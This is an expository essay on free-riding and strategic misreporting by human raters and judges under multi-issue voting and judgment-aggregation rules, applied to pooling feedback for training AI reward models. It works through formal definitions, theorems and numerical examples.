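# Free-riding and strategic misreporting when human feedback on several values is pooled

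## Several issues, one panel and one outcome

In voting theory, free-riding is a way to manipulate a group that decides several questions together. A member falsely opposes an option that they like and that will win anyway. They then seem to have lost on that question and get extra consideration on the others. Lackner, Maly and Nardi (2023) studied this manipulation in *Free-Riding in Multi-Issue Decisions*. AI developers set up a similar group decision when they ask many people to judge a model's answers for accuracy, tone, safety and so on, and merge the judgments into one training signal. Whether the manipulation carries over depends largely on how the judgments are merged.

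Suppose three people, Anna, Boris and Chen, have to decide how an AI assistant will answer questions. All three want it to cite its sources, but Anna wants a formal tone, Boris a friendly one and Chen a terse one. Their pooling rule, which turns the panel's reports into one outcome, picks an outcome in which the member who wins the fewest issues wins as many as possible. If everyone reports honestly, the assistant will cite sources, so each member wins at least one issue. The three tones then tie, and a fixed tie-breaking order selects formal.

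Now Boris pretends to oppose citations. The table shows how many issues each member wins under every possible outcome, based on the ballots they handed in.

| Outcome | Anna | Boris | Chen | Fewest wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citations, formal | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Citations, friendly | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Citations, terse | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| No citations, formal | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| No citations, friendly | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
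| No citations, terse | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Only one outcome gives everyone at least one win, and it has the friendly tone. Boris gets both the tone and the citations he wanted all along, while Anna drops from two wins to one. His strategy doesn't depend on the tie-breaking order. If the panel had drawn the tone by lot, the strategy would have raised his chance of getting the friendly tone from one in three to a certainty.

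### Ballots, satisfaction and two rules

The example adapts one from Lackner and colleagues, whose model is simple enough to state in full. A group of voters faces $k$ issues. Issue $i$ comes with a set of options $C_i$, and each voter $v$ hands in an approval ballot $A_i(v)$, which lists the options in $C_i$ that the voter accepts (there may be more than one). An outcome $w = (w_1, \dots, w_k)$ fixes one option per issue. A voter's satisfaction is the number of issues that go their way:

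$$sat(v, w) = |\{\, i : w_i \in A_i(v) \,\}|$$

A pooling rule has only the ballots, so it uses recorded satisfaction, which is counted from them. True satisfaction is the same count based on what the voter really wants. The two are equal for an honest voter. After the lie, Boris has a recorded satisfaction of 1 and a true satisfaction of 2, and the manipulation depends entirely on that difference.

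The model assumes that preferences are separable, meaning that what a voter wants on one issue doesn't depend on how the others turn out, and that every issue counts the same. Both are simplifications, and the first looks doubtful for AI answers, since someone may want citations in a formal reply but find them absurd in a chatty one. The model is still a sensible place to start because free-riding appears in it even without interdependent preferences or unequal weights.

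The utilitarian rule picks the outcome with the highest total satisfaction:

$$\max_w \sum_v sat(v, w)$$

This total is just the number of approvals that the winning options collect, added up over the issues. Each issue contributes its own part of the sum, so the way to maximise the whole is to give every issue to its most approved option. The max-min rule, which many authors call egalitarian, maximises the satisfaction of the least satisfied voter:

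$$\max_w \min_v sat(v, w)$$

Here the sum no longer splits up, and the issues have to be weighed together.

Another example by Lackner and colleagues shows how much the two rules' outcomes can differ. A hundred voters face four issues, each with the same options a, b and c. On every issue, sixty-six voters approve only a, thirty-three only b, and one only c. The utilitarian rule chooses a on all four issues, for a total satisfaction of 264, and thirty-four people win nothing. The max-min rule requires only that every voter win at least one issue. It may return a, b, c, c, which gives the lone c voter two wins and everybody else one, for a total of 101. Groups have an obvious reason to want something fairer than the utilitarian result, but the max-min result is hardly attractive either.

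Boris's lie is useless under the utilitarian rule. Citations still win, two votes to one, and the three tones are still tied. That difference matters for strategyproofness. A rule is strategyproof if no one can ever gain by misreporting, whatever the others report. Write $F$ for the rule, $R_v$ for voter $v$'s honest report, $R'_v$ for any alternative, $R_{-v}$ for everyone else's reports and $u_v$ for how much $v$ truly values an outcome. Then the condition is

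$$u_v\big(F(R_v, R_{-v})\big) \;\ge\; u_v\big(F(R'_v, R_{-v})\big)$$

for every voter and every combination of reports. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, use the same condition for AI training, with expected values because a trained model's behaviour is partly random. It is a demanding standard. A single profitable lie in a single imaginable election is enough to fail it, so the citations example already proves that the max-min rule is not strategyproof. How often such lies pay in practice, and how often they backfire, is a separate matter.

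### Judgments and preferences

So far the reports have been wishes. Judgment aggregation is a neighbouring field in which they are opinions about what is the case. Grossi and Pigozzi, in *Judgment Aggregation* (2014), define it as the study of how a group can, or cannot, combine individual opinions on logically connected questions into one collective position. Their standard example is a court of three judges. A defendant is liable if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it, so a judge who accepts both premises must accept liability too. (Majorities of the judges need not be so consistent.)

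The opinions can be graded as well as yes-or-no. Dietrich and List (2026), in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, treat both kinds in one framework. One of their examples is an expert panel that estimates a country's productivity per worker, its number of workers and its GDP, which is the product of the first two. For graded judgments, the group might take the average or the median, which is the middle value when the estimates are put in order. The choice affects how far one person can move the result by misreporting. At a country fair in England, the statistician Francis Galton had around 800 people guess the weight of an ox, and the median guess was 1,207 pounds against a true weight of 1,198. One additional guess of a million pounds would have barely changed the median but raised the average by some 1,250 pounds.

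The legal scholars Kornhauser and Sager, quoted by Grossi and Pigozzi, distinguish judgments from preferences by the possibility of error. Two people can want different things without either being wrong, but if they disagree in a judgment, both would agree that at least one of them is mistaken. Rating forms for AI systems often ask for judgments, such as whether a cited source supports the claim next to it, along with what are mostly preferences, such as whether an answer should be friendly. A false report does different damage in each case. Boris hides a taste when he pretends to dislike citations, while a rater who marks a correct answer as incorrect to gain influence elsewhere puts an error into data that someone may later read as evidence.

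### From raters to a reward model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, trains a model on people's reactions to its outputs, which is useful when nobody can write down exactly what a good output is. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides the method into three steps. Developers start with a language model that can already follow a user's questions. They then collect human judgments and use them to fit a reward model, a second model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number. Finally, they adjust the first model, now called the policy, so that its answers earn higher numbers. Raters usually compare two answers and pick the better one, though some forms ask them to score a single answer. RLHF is now one of several stages of training. According to Lambert, it is used for style and other subtle preferences that are hard to quantify,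 and one would expect a panel to disagree about these.

The usual link between comparisons and scores is the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each answer $i$ a score $r_i$ and sets the probability that a rater prefers $i$ to $j$ at

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_i} + e^{r_j}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_i - r_j)}}$$

The probability depends only on the difference between the scores. Equal scores give a probability of one half, a lead of 1 gives about 73 per cent and a lead of 2 about 88 per cent. Fitting the reward model means searching for scores that make the raters' choices as probable as possible. The training procedure computes the penalty $-\log P(\text{chosen} \succ \text{rejected})$ for each comparison and adjusts the model to lower the average penalty.

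This formula doesn't refer to the person who made the choice. Wojtowicz and colleagues describe the common version of RLHF, in which developers pool all the labels and fit a single model, ignoring who produced which. Pooling still settles disagreements, whether or not anyone designed it to. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, point to work showing that such training implicitly applies a known voting rule, most notably the Borda count, which scores an option by how many others each voter ranks below it. But Boris relied on a rule that keeps a running count of each member's wins, and a pool of anonymous comparisons doesn't obviously contain such a count.

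### Kinds of misreporting

A rater who likes citations may still label an uncited answer as better than a cited one, for several quite different reasons.

The rater may be free-riding. If so, the rater has given a label opposite to their real preference on an issue they expect to win anyway, in order to get a better result on another issue.

Exaggeration inflates the strength of a preference without changing its direction, so it cannot explain this particular label, but it is the other main way for a rater to gain influence. It works when the strength of a preference affects the outcome. On a ten-point scale, Chen, who finds friendly answers slightly tiresome, can give them all a one. Comparisons also convey strength, though less visibly. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a rater with a mild preference for terser answers would choose them perhaps 60 per cent of the time, but Chen can choose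 them every time. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that in their model of pooled RLHF a rater always gains by scaling up the reported preference in this way. Raters cannot exaggerate if they cast a plain vote for one side or the other on each question and the rule settles each question by those votes alone.

A careless answer, unlike a strategic one, isn't meant to influence the outcome. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) draws on sixty years of survey research in which people readily answer questions they have no opinion about, or make up a preference from whatever the form brings to mind. When the researchers removed the most inconsistent raters from real rating data, the majority verdict on whether content was harmful flipped for 18.6 per cent of prompts. One of their remedies is to ask the same question twice, because an answer with no opinion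 behind it tends to change. This helps little against free-riding, since a strategic rater can tell the same lie both times. A consistent but surprising answer may also be honest. Ghafouri and colleagues note that "helpful" means informative to one rater and emotionally supportive to another, so each may be reporting honestly on a different quality.

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, distinguish the strategic behaviour they study from data poisoning, in which an adversary corrupts the training data. Researchers who study poisoning typically assume that an attacker controls some fraction of the data, sometimes including the material being compared as well as the labels, and examine how much harm a training method can withstand. The strategic rater in Kleine Buening and colleagues' work controls only their own labels and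 wants a model that suits their own preferences. The distinction is one of motive, and the labels may look identical in both cases. A method is strategyproof if such a rater does at least as well, on average, by labelling according to their true preferences as by labelling according to any others. It therefore removes the rater's reason to give a bad label, rather than limiting the damage the label can do, as a defence against poisoning does.

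Unlike the other kinds of misreporting, free-riding also requires the issues to be linked, so that a report on one can change the outcome on another. Logical constraints link issues when the answers to some restrict which answers to others are consistent, as contract and breach do with liability. Weights link them when the rule gives more say to members with lower recorded satisfaction, which is what Boris exploited. Shared limits link them when raters have a fixed budget of points or comparisons to spread over the issues, or when one answer has to serve competing wishes. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a detailed reply that one user prefers and another finds too verbose.

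## How free-riding works and which voting rules allow it

Boris got his friendly tone because the max-min rule favoured him on that issue to make up for his recorded loss on another. Many other rules also compensate for recorded losses, though to very different degrees, and members can exploit nearly all of them in the way Boris did.

### What counts as free-riding

The formal definition by Lackner and colleagues starts from the honest ballots, which produce some outcome $w$. Voter $v$ then replaces their ballots on a set of issues $I$ with false ones, written $A^*_i(v)$, while all other ballots stay as they were. Call the new outcome $w^*$. The voter has free-ridden on $I$ if three things hold for every issue $i$ in that set:

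$$w_i \in A_i(v), \qquad w_i \notin A^*_i(v), \qquad w^*_i = w_i$$

A voter free-rides when they truly approve of the winner, cast a false ballot that leaves it out, and it wins anyway. The third condition limits free-riding to issues on which the voter's support isn't needed. In the opening example, that condition would have failed if all three members had left citations off their ballots and citations had lost.

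None of the three conditions mentions the issues outside $I$, so a voter can free-ride without gaining anything. They may end up with more true satisfaction than before, the same amount or less. Lackner and colleagues keep the act and its success apart on purpose, because otherwise nobody could ask how risky free-riding is (harmful free-riding would be impossible by definition). They say that a rule can be manipulated by free-riding if there is at least one election in which the act does pay, that is, in which

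$$sat(v, w^*) > sat(v, w)$$

with satisfaction counted from the voter's honest ballots. The free-rider wins every issue in $I$ both before and after the lie, so the whole of any gain or loss has to come from the other issues.

A generalised version relaxes the third condition by letting the winner on an issue in $I$ change, provided that the voter truly approves the new winner as well ($w^*_i \in A_i(v)$). Suppose Dana, Emil and Farah have to choose between footnotes and links for citations, and between a formal and a friendly tone. Dana accepts both kinds of citation, Emil wants footnotes and Farah wants links. Dana and Emil prefer a friendly tone, and Farah prefers a formal one. Under the max-min rule, footnotes with a formal tone and links with a friendly tone are tied, because only these two outcomes give everyone at least one win. Suppose the tie-breaking order selects the first, which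 gives Dana one win. If she then claims to accept only links, the first outcome appears to give her no wins, so the rule selects the second and she wins both issues.

Dana changed the result on citations, so this isn't free-riding in the narrow sense. She loses nothing only because she likes footnotes and links equally, and the generalised definition assumes that voters like all the options they approve equally. That assumption is convenient for approval ballots, but it is probably a poor one for people who accept two options and like one much better.

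### Two families of rules

Lackner and colleagues study two families of rules that cover the range between the utilitarian and max-min rules. The families differ in how they measure whether a voter is behind.

An OWA rule (the letters stand for "ordered weighted average") compares voters with each other. For each possible outcome $w$, it puts the voters' satisfaction scores in increasing order, $s_1 \le s_2 \le \dots \le s_n$, and computes

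$$OWA_\alpha(w) = \alpha_1 s_1 + \alpha_2 s_2 + \dots + \alpha_n s_n$$

The outcome with the highest score wins, and a fixed order breaks ties. The weight $\alpha_1$ applies to whoever is least satisfied under a given outcome, so the same person can have different weights in different outcomes. Equal weights give the utilitarian rule, while weights of $(1, 0, \dots, 0)$ give the max-min rule, which depends only on the satisfaction of the worst-off person.

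That last feature explains why the max-min rule could return the strange outcome a, b, c, c in the election with a hundred voters. The leximin rule repairs this. It compares two outcomes by their least satisfied voters, then, if those are equal, by the second-least satisfied, and so on up the list. It belongs to the OWA family too, with the weights

$$\alpha = \left(1, \; \frac{1}{kn}, \; \frac{1}{k^2n^2}, \; \dots \right)$$

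for $k$ issues and $n$ voters. Each weight is so much smaller than the one before that no gain further up the list can make up for the loss of a single win lower down. With four issues and a hundred voters, the second-worst-off voter already counts for only a four-hundredth as much as the worst-off. The remaining ninety-eight count for less still, and none of them can gain more than four wins.

A Thiele rule compares each voter only with a fixed scale. The scale is a function $f$, where $f(i)$ is the value of a voter's $i$-th win. It starts above zero and never increases, so a second win is worth at most as much as a first. The score of an outcome adds up the wins of all voters:

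$$Thiele_f(w) = \sum_{v} \; \sum_{i=1}^{sat(v,w)} f(i)$$

If every win is worth 1, this is the utilitarian rule. The best-known alternative is Proportional Approval Voting (PAV), which uses $f(i) = 1/i$, so a voter's first win counts 1, the second 1/2, and the third 1/3. Neither the max-min rule nor leximin belongs to this family.

The example of the hundred voters shows how much these rules can differ. Each voter approves the same single option throughout, and the order of the letters within an outcome does not affect the scores.

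| Outcome | Wins per a voter (66) | Wins per b voter (33) | Wins for the c voter | Total satisfaction | PAV score | Chosen by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, a, a, a | 4 | 0 | 0 | 264 | 137.5 | Utilitarian rule |
| a, a, a, b | 3 | 1 | 0 | 231 | 154 | PAV |
| a, a, b, c | 2 | 1 | 1 | 166 | 133 | Leximin rule |
| a, b, c, c | 1 | 1 | 2 | 101 | 100.5 | Max-min rule (one of several possible choices) |

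Under PAV, the a voters win three issues but not a fourth, because a fourth win would add only 66 × 1/4 = 16.5 points, while a first win for the b voters adds 33. The lone c voter wins nothing, because a first win for them would add one point, compared with 22 for the a voters' third win. Leximin gives the c voter a quarter of all decisions. It isn't obvious which rule is fairer. The b voters, a third of the panel, get a quarter of the issues under both, so the disagreement is about how much a single voter should get.

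### Deciding one issue at a time

The rules so far compare whole outcomes, so all the ballots must be in before any issue is settled. A sequential rule settles the issues one at a time, either in the order they come up or with the important ones first if the panel prefers. At each step it picks the option that gives the best score when combined with the winners so far, and it never changes earlier decisions. This makes the result easy to compute, whereas finding the best complete outcome can be very hard.

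In the sequential version of a Thiele rule, a voter who has won $s$ issues so far has weight $f(s+1)$, the value of their next win, and each issue goes to the option whose supporters have the largest total weight. Under sequential PAV, everyone starts with a weight of 1, which falls to 1/2 after one win and 1/3 after two.

With the hundred voters and ties broken alphabetically, sequential PAV chooses a on the first issue. On the second, the a voters count for 66 × 1/2 = 33, which ties them with the thirty-three b voters, so a wins again. The rule then chooses b, by 33 to 22, and finally a, which gives the same mix as ordinary PAV. Sequential leximin chooses a, b, c and a, the same mix as ordinary leximin. But the sequential max-min rule chooses a on all four issues, which is the utilitarian outcome, even though the rule is meant to protect the worst-off. After the first issue, the b voters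 and the c voter have no wins, and it would take two more decisions to give them all one. Because the rule considers only one issue at a time, every option is tied at every step, and a wins alphabetically.

Free-riding is easiest to follow in a sequential rule, where each voter's weight is explicit. In an example with four voters and two issues, all four approve a on the first issue. On the second, voters 1 and 2 approve b, voters 3 and 4 approve a, and ties go to a. If everyone is honest, a wins the first issue and each voter's weight drops to 1/2. The second issue is then tied, with a total weight of 1 on each side, so a wins again.

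Suppose instead that voter 1 votes against a on the first issue. a still wins with the other three votes, but voter 1 appears to have lost and so keeps a weight of 1. On the second issue, b now has 1 + 1/2 = 1.5 against 1 for a, so b wins. Voter 1 gets the preferred outcome on both issues, but would have got it on only one by voting honestly.

The example has a tie to keep the numbers small, but free-riding can work without one. If voter 2 had already won one more issue than the others, honest ballots would give b a weight of 1/2 + 1/3, or about 0.83, and b would lose to a, which would have 1. After the same lie by voter 1, b would have about 1.33 and would win.

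How much the lie is worth depends on the voter's record. Under sequential PAV, someone with $s$ wins has a weight of $1/(s+1)$, and having falsely opposed one of those winners would have left them with $1/s$ instead. The difference is

$$\frac{1}{s} - \frac{1}{s+1} = \frac{1}{s(s+1)}$$

which is 1/2 for a voter with one win, 1/6 for a voter with two and 1/12 for a voter with three. A single lie therefore buys less and less. The definition allows a voter to free-ride on several issues, however, and one who falsely opposed every winner so far would still have the full weight of 1, however much they had really won.

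### Why nearly every fair rule is open to it

The central theorem in Lackner and colleagues' 2023 paper is that voters can use free-riding to manipulate every OWA rule and every Thiele rule except the utilitarian one, and that the same is true of the sequential versions. For each rule, the proof constructs a small election in which a voter benefits from misreporting.

The four-voter example, with more issues before the last one, also works for sequential Thiele rules. If a Thiele rule isn't utilitarian, there is a number $k$ with $f(k) > f(k+1)$. Let the four voters agree on a for the first $k$ issues and split two against two on the next. If they all vote honestly, each has weight $f(k+1)$ on the last issue, and the tie goes to a. If voter 1 falsely opposes a on one of the earlier issues, a still wins that issue, but voter 1 then has the larger weight $f(k)$ on the last issue and tips it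 to b. The earlier issues are needed because a rule might count the first ten wins equally before it begins to discount, and free-riding is then useless until somebody has won ten issues.

The same election also allows free-riding when a Thiele rule compares complete outcomes. Under PAV with two issues, the outcomes (a, a) and (a, b) both score 5 if everyone is honest. After voter 1's lie, (a, a) scores 4, (a, b) scores 4.5, and the two outcomes in which b wins the first issue score 3 or less, so (a, b) wins.

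OWA rules need a different construction, because a voter's weight depends on how their score ranks against the others' scores. There are again two issues. On the first, voters 1 and 2 approve the same option, and each of the others approves an option that nobody else wants. On the second, voters 1 and 2 approve different options, and everyone else approves both. With honest ballots, the option that voters 1 and 2 share wins the first issue. The second issue then gives one of them a second win and leaves every other voter with one. An OWA rule depends only on the sorted list of scores, so the two possible outcomes tie, and the tie-breaking order favours voter 1.

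Voter 2 now pretends to want something else on the first issue. If voter 1 wins both issues, the sorted list reads 0, 1, …, 1, 2. If voter 2 gets the second issue, it reads 1, 1, …, 1. The totals are equal, and the difference in score is

$$(\alpha_1 + \dots + \alpha_n) - (\alpha_2 + \dots + \alpha_{n-1} + 2\alpha_n) = \alpha_1 - \alpha_n$$

This is positive whenever the least satisfied voter has more weight than the most satisfied, so the rule gives the second issue to voter 2, who has truly won both. The size of the difference doesn't matter. In the opening example, weights of 3, 2 and 1 would have served Boris just as well as the max-min rule did, and so would weights of 1.01, 1 and 1. (The definition of an OWA rule also admits weights that favour the best-off. The proof doesn't deal with those, but nobody who wanted a fair outcome would choose them.)

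Both constructions rely on a difference between a voter's recorded and true satisfaction. Voters can create this difference, without changing the outcome, by misreporting their preference on any issue where the option they favor would win without their support. Giving less help to voters who seem to have lost doesn't remove the incentive to misreport, because some election will be close enough for a small amount of help to decide it.

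### The utilitarian exception

Free-riding doesn't work under the utilitarian rule because the rule decides each issue regardless of how voters fared on the others. A free-rider can gain only on other issues, and a false ballot on one issue can't affect those. Generalised free-riding fails for the same reason. Dana could change the panel's decision from footnotes to links, but she likes both equally, and the decision on tone would stay the same.

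Any rule that treats issues separately is immune to free-riding in this way, but it may still be easy to manipulate by other means. For example, a rule might split each voter's single vote on an issue evenly among the options they approve. On some issue, voter 1 approves a and b, voter 2 approves b, and voters 3 and 4 approve c. The honest totals are 0.5 for a, 1.5 for b and 2 for c, so c wins. If voter 1 conceals the approval of a, b rises to 2 and wins the tie alphabetically. Voter 1 gains by lying, but this is not free-riding, because a was going to lose anyway and no other issue was involved. The rule is therefore immune to free-riding but not strategyproof, since strategyproofness rules out every profitable lie.

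The utilitarian rule also passes the stricter test. Elkind, Neoh and Teh (2024), in *Temporal Elections*, study a group that makes one choice at each of several points in time, with voters submitting all their approvals at the start. Apart from the timing, the model is the same as before, and a voter's utility is again the number of choices they approve. They show that picking the outcome with the highest total utility is strategyproof. This is easy to check for a single issue with a fixed tie-breaking order. An honest ballot already gives each option the voter likes all the support that the voter can give, and gives the others none. If an option they dislike still wins, any other ballot can only weaken the options they like or strengthen ones they don't. Lying therefore can't turn a loss into a win on that issue, and because the issues don't interact, it can't raise the voter's total utility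 either.

This argument depends on approvals being all or nothing. A voter who accepts both a and b but much prefers a could have good reason to leave b off the ballot. A rule that adds up reported strengths of preference, which many authors would also call utilitarian, is vulnerable to misreporting too, because it rewards exaggeration.

The max-min rule does much worse. According to Elkind and colleagues, no deterministic procedure (one that doesn't use a lottery) can be strategyproof and always return a max-min outcome, even when every voter approves at least one option on every issue. A better way of breaking ties therefore wouldn't have protected the panel from Boris or someone like him.

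Panels could avoid free-riding by choosing the option with the most approvals on each issue, but minorities would lose out, as the thirty-four voters with no wins did. When voters split into two camps, the losing side can be nearly half of them. Elkind and colleagues give the example of a population in which 51 per cent always approve one option and 49 per cent always approve another.

### How little fairness it takes

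The 2023 theorem covers two families of rules, but fair rules outside them also seem unlikely to resist free-riding. In the later version of the paper, published in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*, Lackner and colleagues report that "even weak fairness considerations enable free-riding".

Free-riding is possible even under a rule that uses fairness only to break ties. Suppose a panel gives every issue to its most approved option. If two options are exactly tied, the side with fewer recorded past wins prevails, and a fixed order settles any remaining tie. This rule never sacrifices total satisfaction for fairness, so a utilitarian could have chosen any of its outcomes. In the four-voter example, if everyone votes honestly, the two sides of the second issue have equal records and the fixed order selects a. If voter 1 falsely opposes a on the first issue, the supporters of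 b have one recorded win between them and the supporters of a have two, so b wins.

Two features of the rule were enough to allow free-riding: an option still won when all but one member approved it, and ties went to the side that appeared to have lost more. It is hard to think of a fair procedure across issues that has neither feature. The example also narrows the utilitarian exception. Choosing the outcome with the highest total satisfaction protects a panel from free-riding only if ties are broken without regard to the other issues.

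The 2023 abstract describes free-riding as "largely unavoidable", while the journal abstract describes it as "often possible". The second phrase gives a panel a better idea of what to expect. Under almost any fair rule, a voter can gain by free-riding in some election, so a designer can't rule it out entirely, but in many elections nobody can gain from it. Both versions of the paper add that free-riding is risky for the individual who tries it.

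### Free-riding in committee elections

The idea of free-riding is older than the study of multi-issue decisions. Under the single transferable vote, where voters rank candidates to elect several representatives at once, some voters do not rank their favourite first if that candidate is certain to win a seat. Parties organise this on a larger scale when they ask supporters to vote for whichever of the party's candidates are least secure.

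With approval ballots, a voter can free-ride on a committee election by leaving a sure winner off the ballot. Botan (2021), in *Manipulability of Thiele Methods on Party-List Profiles*, gives an example with PAV, five voters and three seats. Three voters approve candidates a, b and c, and the other two approve b, c and d. If all vote honestly, the committee of a, b and c wins with a score of 8.5, against about 8.17 for b, c and d. If one of the last two voters instead approves only d, b and c still have enough support, but that voter appears to have no representative unless d gets a seat. The committee of a, b and c now scores 7, and b, c and d win without a tie-break at about 7.33, so the voter gets all three of their favourites.

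The two definitions differ in detail. Botan's covers any shortened ballot that gets the voter a better result, whether or not the omitted candidates are winners. In the multi-issue version, the winner must stay the same, the voter may name a false favourite instead of just leaving something out, and the voter doesn't have to gain. Lackner and colleagues describe the two notions as related in essence but technically distinct.

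Botan reports a more general impossibility theorem for committee elections, by Peters. It shows that no approval rule that always returns a single committee can be both proportional and strategyproof. The theorem needs only very weak versions of both properties, and for strategyproofness it is enough that voters can't gain by leaving candidates they approve of off their ballots. Every proportional rule of this kind is therefore open to free-riding.

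Botan finds that the conflict disappears in one special case, when ballots follow party lines, so that any two voters approve either exactly the same candidates or none in common. Thiele rules are then immune to free-riding, at least for a broad class of assumptions about how voters compare sets of tied committees. A party's supporters regard its candidates as interchangeable. If a supporter drops a sure winner from the ballot, that candidate has slightly less support than the party's other candidates, but the party has no stronger claim to another seat.

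This protection does not carry over to issues that a panel settles one at a time. Suppose six voters cast party-line ballots on two issues. Four approve b on both, two approve a on both, and ties go to a. Sequential PAV gives the first issue to b, by 4 to 2. The four b voters then count for half each, or 2 in total, so the second issue is tied and goes to a. If one of the b voters instead names a third option on the first issue, b still wins it by 3 to 2, and then wins the second by 2.5 to 2. Ordinary PAV compares complete outcomes. With the same lie, it would give the first issue to a and the second to b, so the liar would still win only one issue. Sequential PAV can't switch the first issue to a, because it has already settled that issue by the time the lie changes a result.

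## Misreporting when judgments are logically connected

Free-riding depends on a rule that gives more say to panel members who seem to have lost. If the issues are logically connected, members can also gain by lying under rules that don't do this.

### Majorities that contradict each other

In the court case from the opening section, a defendant is liable if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it. Each of these propositions is an issue with two options, yes and no. Endriss, Grandi and Porello (2012), in *Complexity of Judgment Aggregation*, give the three judges these opinions:

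| | Valid contract? | Defendant broke it? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Two judges find that the contract was valid and two find that it was broken, but only Judge 1 finds both, so only Judge 1 finds the defendant liable. If the court decides each issue by majority, it finds that the defendant broke a valid contract but isn't liable. These findings are inconsistent, even though each judge's own views are consistent.

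Two standard procedures avoid the contradiction. Under premise-based voting, the judges vote only on the contract and the breach, and the court derives the verdict from the results, so the defendant is liable. Under conclusion-based voting, the judges vote only on liability and the court takes no position on the contract or the breach, so the defendant is not liable. Supporters of premise-based voting point out that it gives public reasons for a verdict. It is also more likely to produce the correct verdict if the judges form their opinions independently and each is more often right than wrong on each premise.

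That advantage depends on honest votes. Suppose the court uses premise-based voting and Judge 3 cares only about the verdict. Judge 3 thinks there was no contract, but the other two judges outvote Judge 3 on that question. If Judge 3 falsely denies the breach, the vote on it changes from two to one in favour to two to one against, and the court finds the defendant not liable. Judge 2 could get the same result by falsely denying the contract.

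Judge 3 isn't free-riding, because changing the verdict means giving up a true finding, whereas Boris opposed citations and got them anyway. The court agrees with Judge 3 on one of the three issues with or without the lie, so a judge who cared equally about all three would have no reason to lie. The lie becomes more valuable when more conclusions depend on the same premises. If damages and legal costs also followed from liability, Judge 3 would lose one issue and win three by lying.

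Endriss and colleagues prove that deciding whether a member can gain in this way is NP-complete, so no known method does it quickly in every large case. Working out the verdict itself is easy. The proof uses a conclusion so complicated that the liar has to search through many combinations of premises to find one that makes it true. A court with two premises has few combinations to search, so this difficulty does not protect it from misreporting.

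### Opportunities to manipulate

Dietrich and List (2007), in *Strategy-proof judgment aggregation*, separate the opportunity to manipulate from the motive. They say a member can manipulate a rule on some issue if the group's answer differs from the member's own and a false report, possibly about other issues, would make the two match. A rule is non-manipulable if no member has such an opportunity. The definition doesn't refer to preferences, so Judge 3 has an opportunity whether or not the verdict matters to them.

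The central result is Dietrich and List's proof that a rule accepting every combination of consistent and complete individual judgments is non-manipulable if and only if it is independent and monotonic. A rule is independent if the group's answer on each issue depends only on the members' answers on that issue. It is monotonic if additional support for an answer never causes the group to drop it.

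Independence is necessary because, without it, there are two sets of reports with identical votes on some issue but different group answers on it. If one set is changed into the other by replacing one member's reports at a time, the group's answer flips at some step, although nobody has changed their vote on that issue. The member whose reports changed at that step agrees with one of the two answers. If honest reporting would produce the other, the member can get the preferred answer by lying about different issues. Monotonicity is more obviously necessary, since without it a member could sometimes help an answer by voting against it.

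Premise-based voting isn't independent, because the verdict depends on votes about the contract and the breach. Conclusion-based voting has both properties but leaves the premises undecided. Could another rule decide the premises and the verdict consistently and still be non-manipulable?

For many agendas, meaning the sets of propositions a group judges, no rule for combining judgments can prevent strategic misreporting unless one member decides everything. Dietrich and List prove this for agendas in which a chain of implications connects any two propositions, where each step may rely on other propositions from the agenda. The rule must work for all consistent and complete individual judgments, always return a consistent and complete outcome, and be able to accept or reject any proposition that is neither a tautology nor a contradiction. Under these conditions, only dictatorships are non-manipulable.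 The result resembles the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem of the 1970s, which says that only dictatorships are strategyproof ways to pick a single winner when at least three candidates can win.

The theorem applies to the court only if the judges can also reject the legal rule that connects contract and breach to liability. If the law fixes that rule, the court can accept each of the three propositions when all the judges accept it, and reject it otherwise. The results are always consistent, no judge can gain by lying, and no judge is a dictator. However, this procedure favors the defendant, because any single judge can prevent a finding of liability.

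Courts could also allow some questions to stay open. Suppose a court of $n$ judges accepts a proposition only if at least $m$ of them do, and may accept neither a proposition nor its negation. Let $z$ be the size of the largest set of propositions that is inconsistent as a whole but becomes consistent if any one of them is removed. The court never contradicts itself if

$$m > n - \frac{n}{z}$$

If the court accepts a proposition, at most $n - m$ judges reject it. If the court accepted all $z$ propositions in an inconsistent set, there would be at most $z(n-m)$ rejections among them, which is fewer than $n$. At least one judge would then have accepted the whole set, which no consistent judge does. In the court case, contract, breach, the legal rule and non-liability form an inconsistent set of four, so a court of nine would need seven votes to accept a proposition.

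Ordinary majorities are safe if the judges can be lined up so that, for each proposition, everyone who accepts it is on one side and everyone who rejects it is on the other. With an odd number of judges, the majority then agrees with the middle judge on every proposition. The three judges in the table can't be lined up this way, because each is alone on one issue and would have to be at an end of the line, which has only two ends.

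### What the members want

People benefit from an opportunity to lie only if they want the result the lie would produce. Dietrich and List imagine the owner of an oil company who believes that carbon dioxide emissions cause global warming but wants the group to deny it, because taxes will rise if the group accepts it. If the group decides by majority vote, the owner has good reason to lie.

The owner's preferences contradict their judgments. For members who want the group to agree with them, Dietrich and List assume only that a member likes one outcome at least as much as another if it matches the member's judgments on every issue where the other does. This leaves open how the member compares outcomes that match on different issues. They prove that a rule is strategyproof for all preferences of this kind exactly when it is non-manipulable.

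Some members care about only part of the agenda. Reason-oriented members want the group to share their judgments on the premises, while outcome-oriented members care only about the conclusion. Premise-based voting is strategyproof for reason-oriented members. If Judge 3 were reason-oriented, denying the breach would mean giving up a finding they care about to get a verdict that doesn't matter to them.

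If all three judges are outcome-oriented, denying both premises is an optimal strategy for Judges 2 and 3, whatever the others do. The defendant then goes free, just as under conclusion-based voting. Dietrich and List show that whenever a conclusion requires all of its premises, or at least one of them, outcome-oriented members have optimal strategies under which both procedures reach the same conclusion. But under premise-based voting, the court also declares that there was no contract and no breach, and each finding contradicts what a majority of the judges believe.

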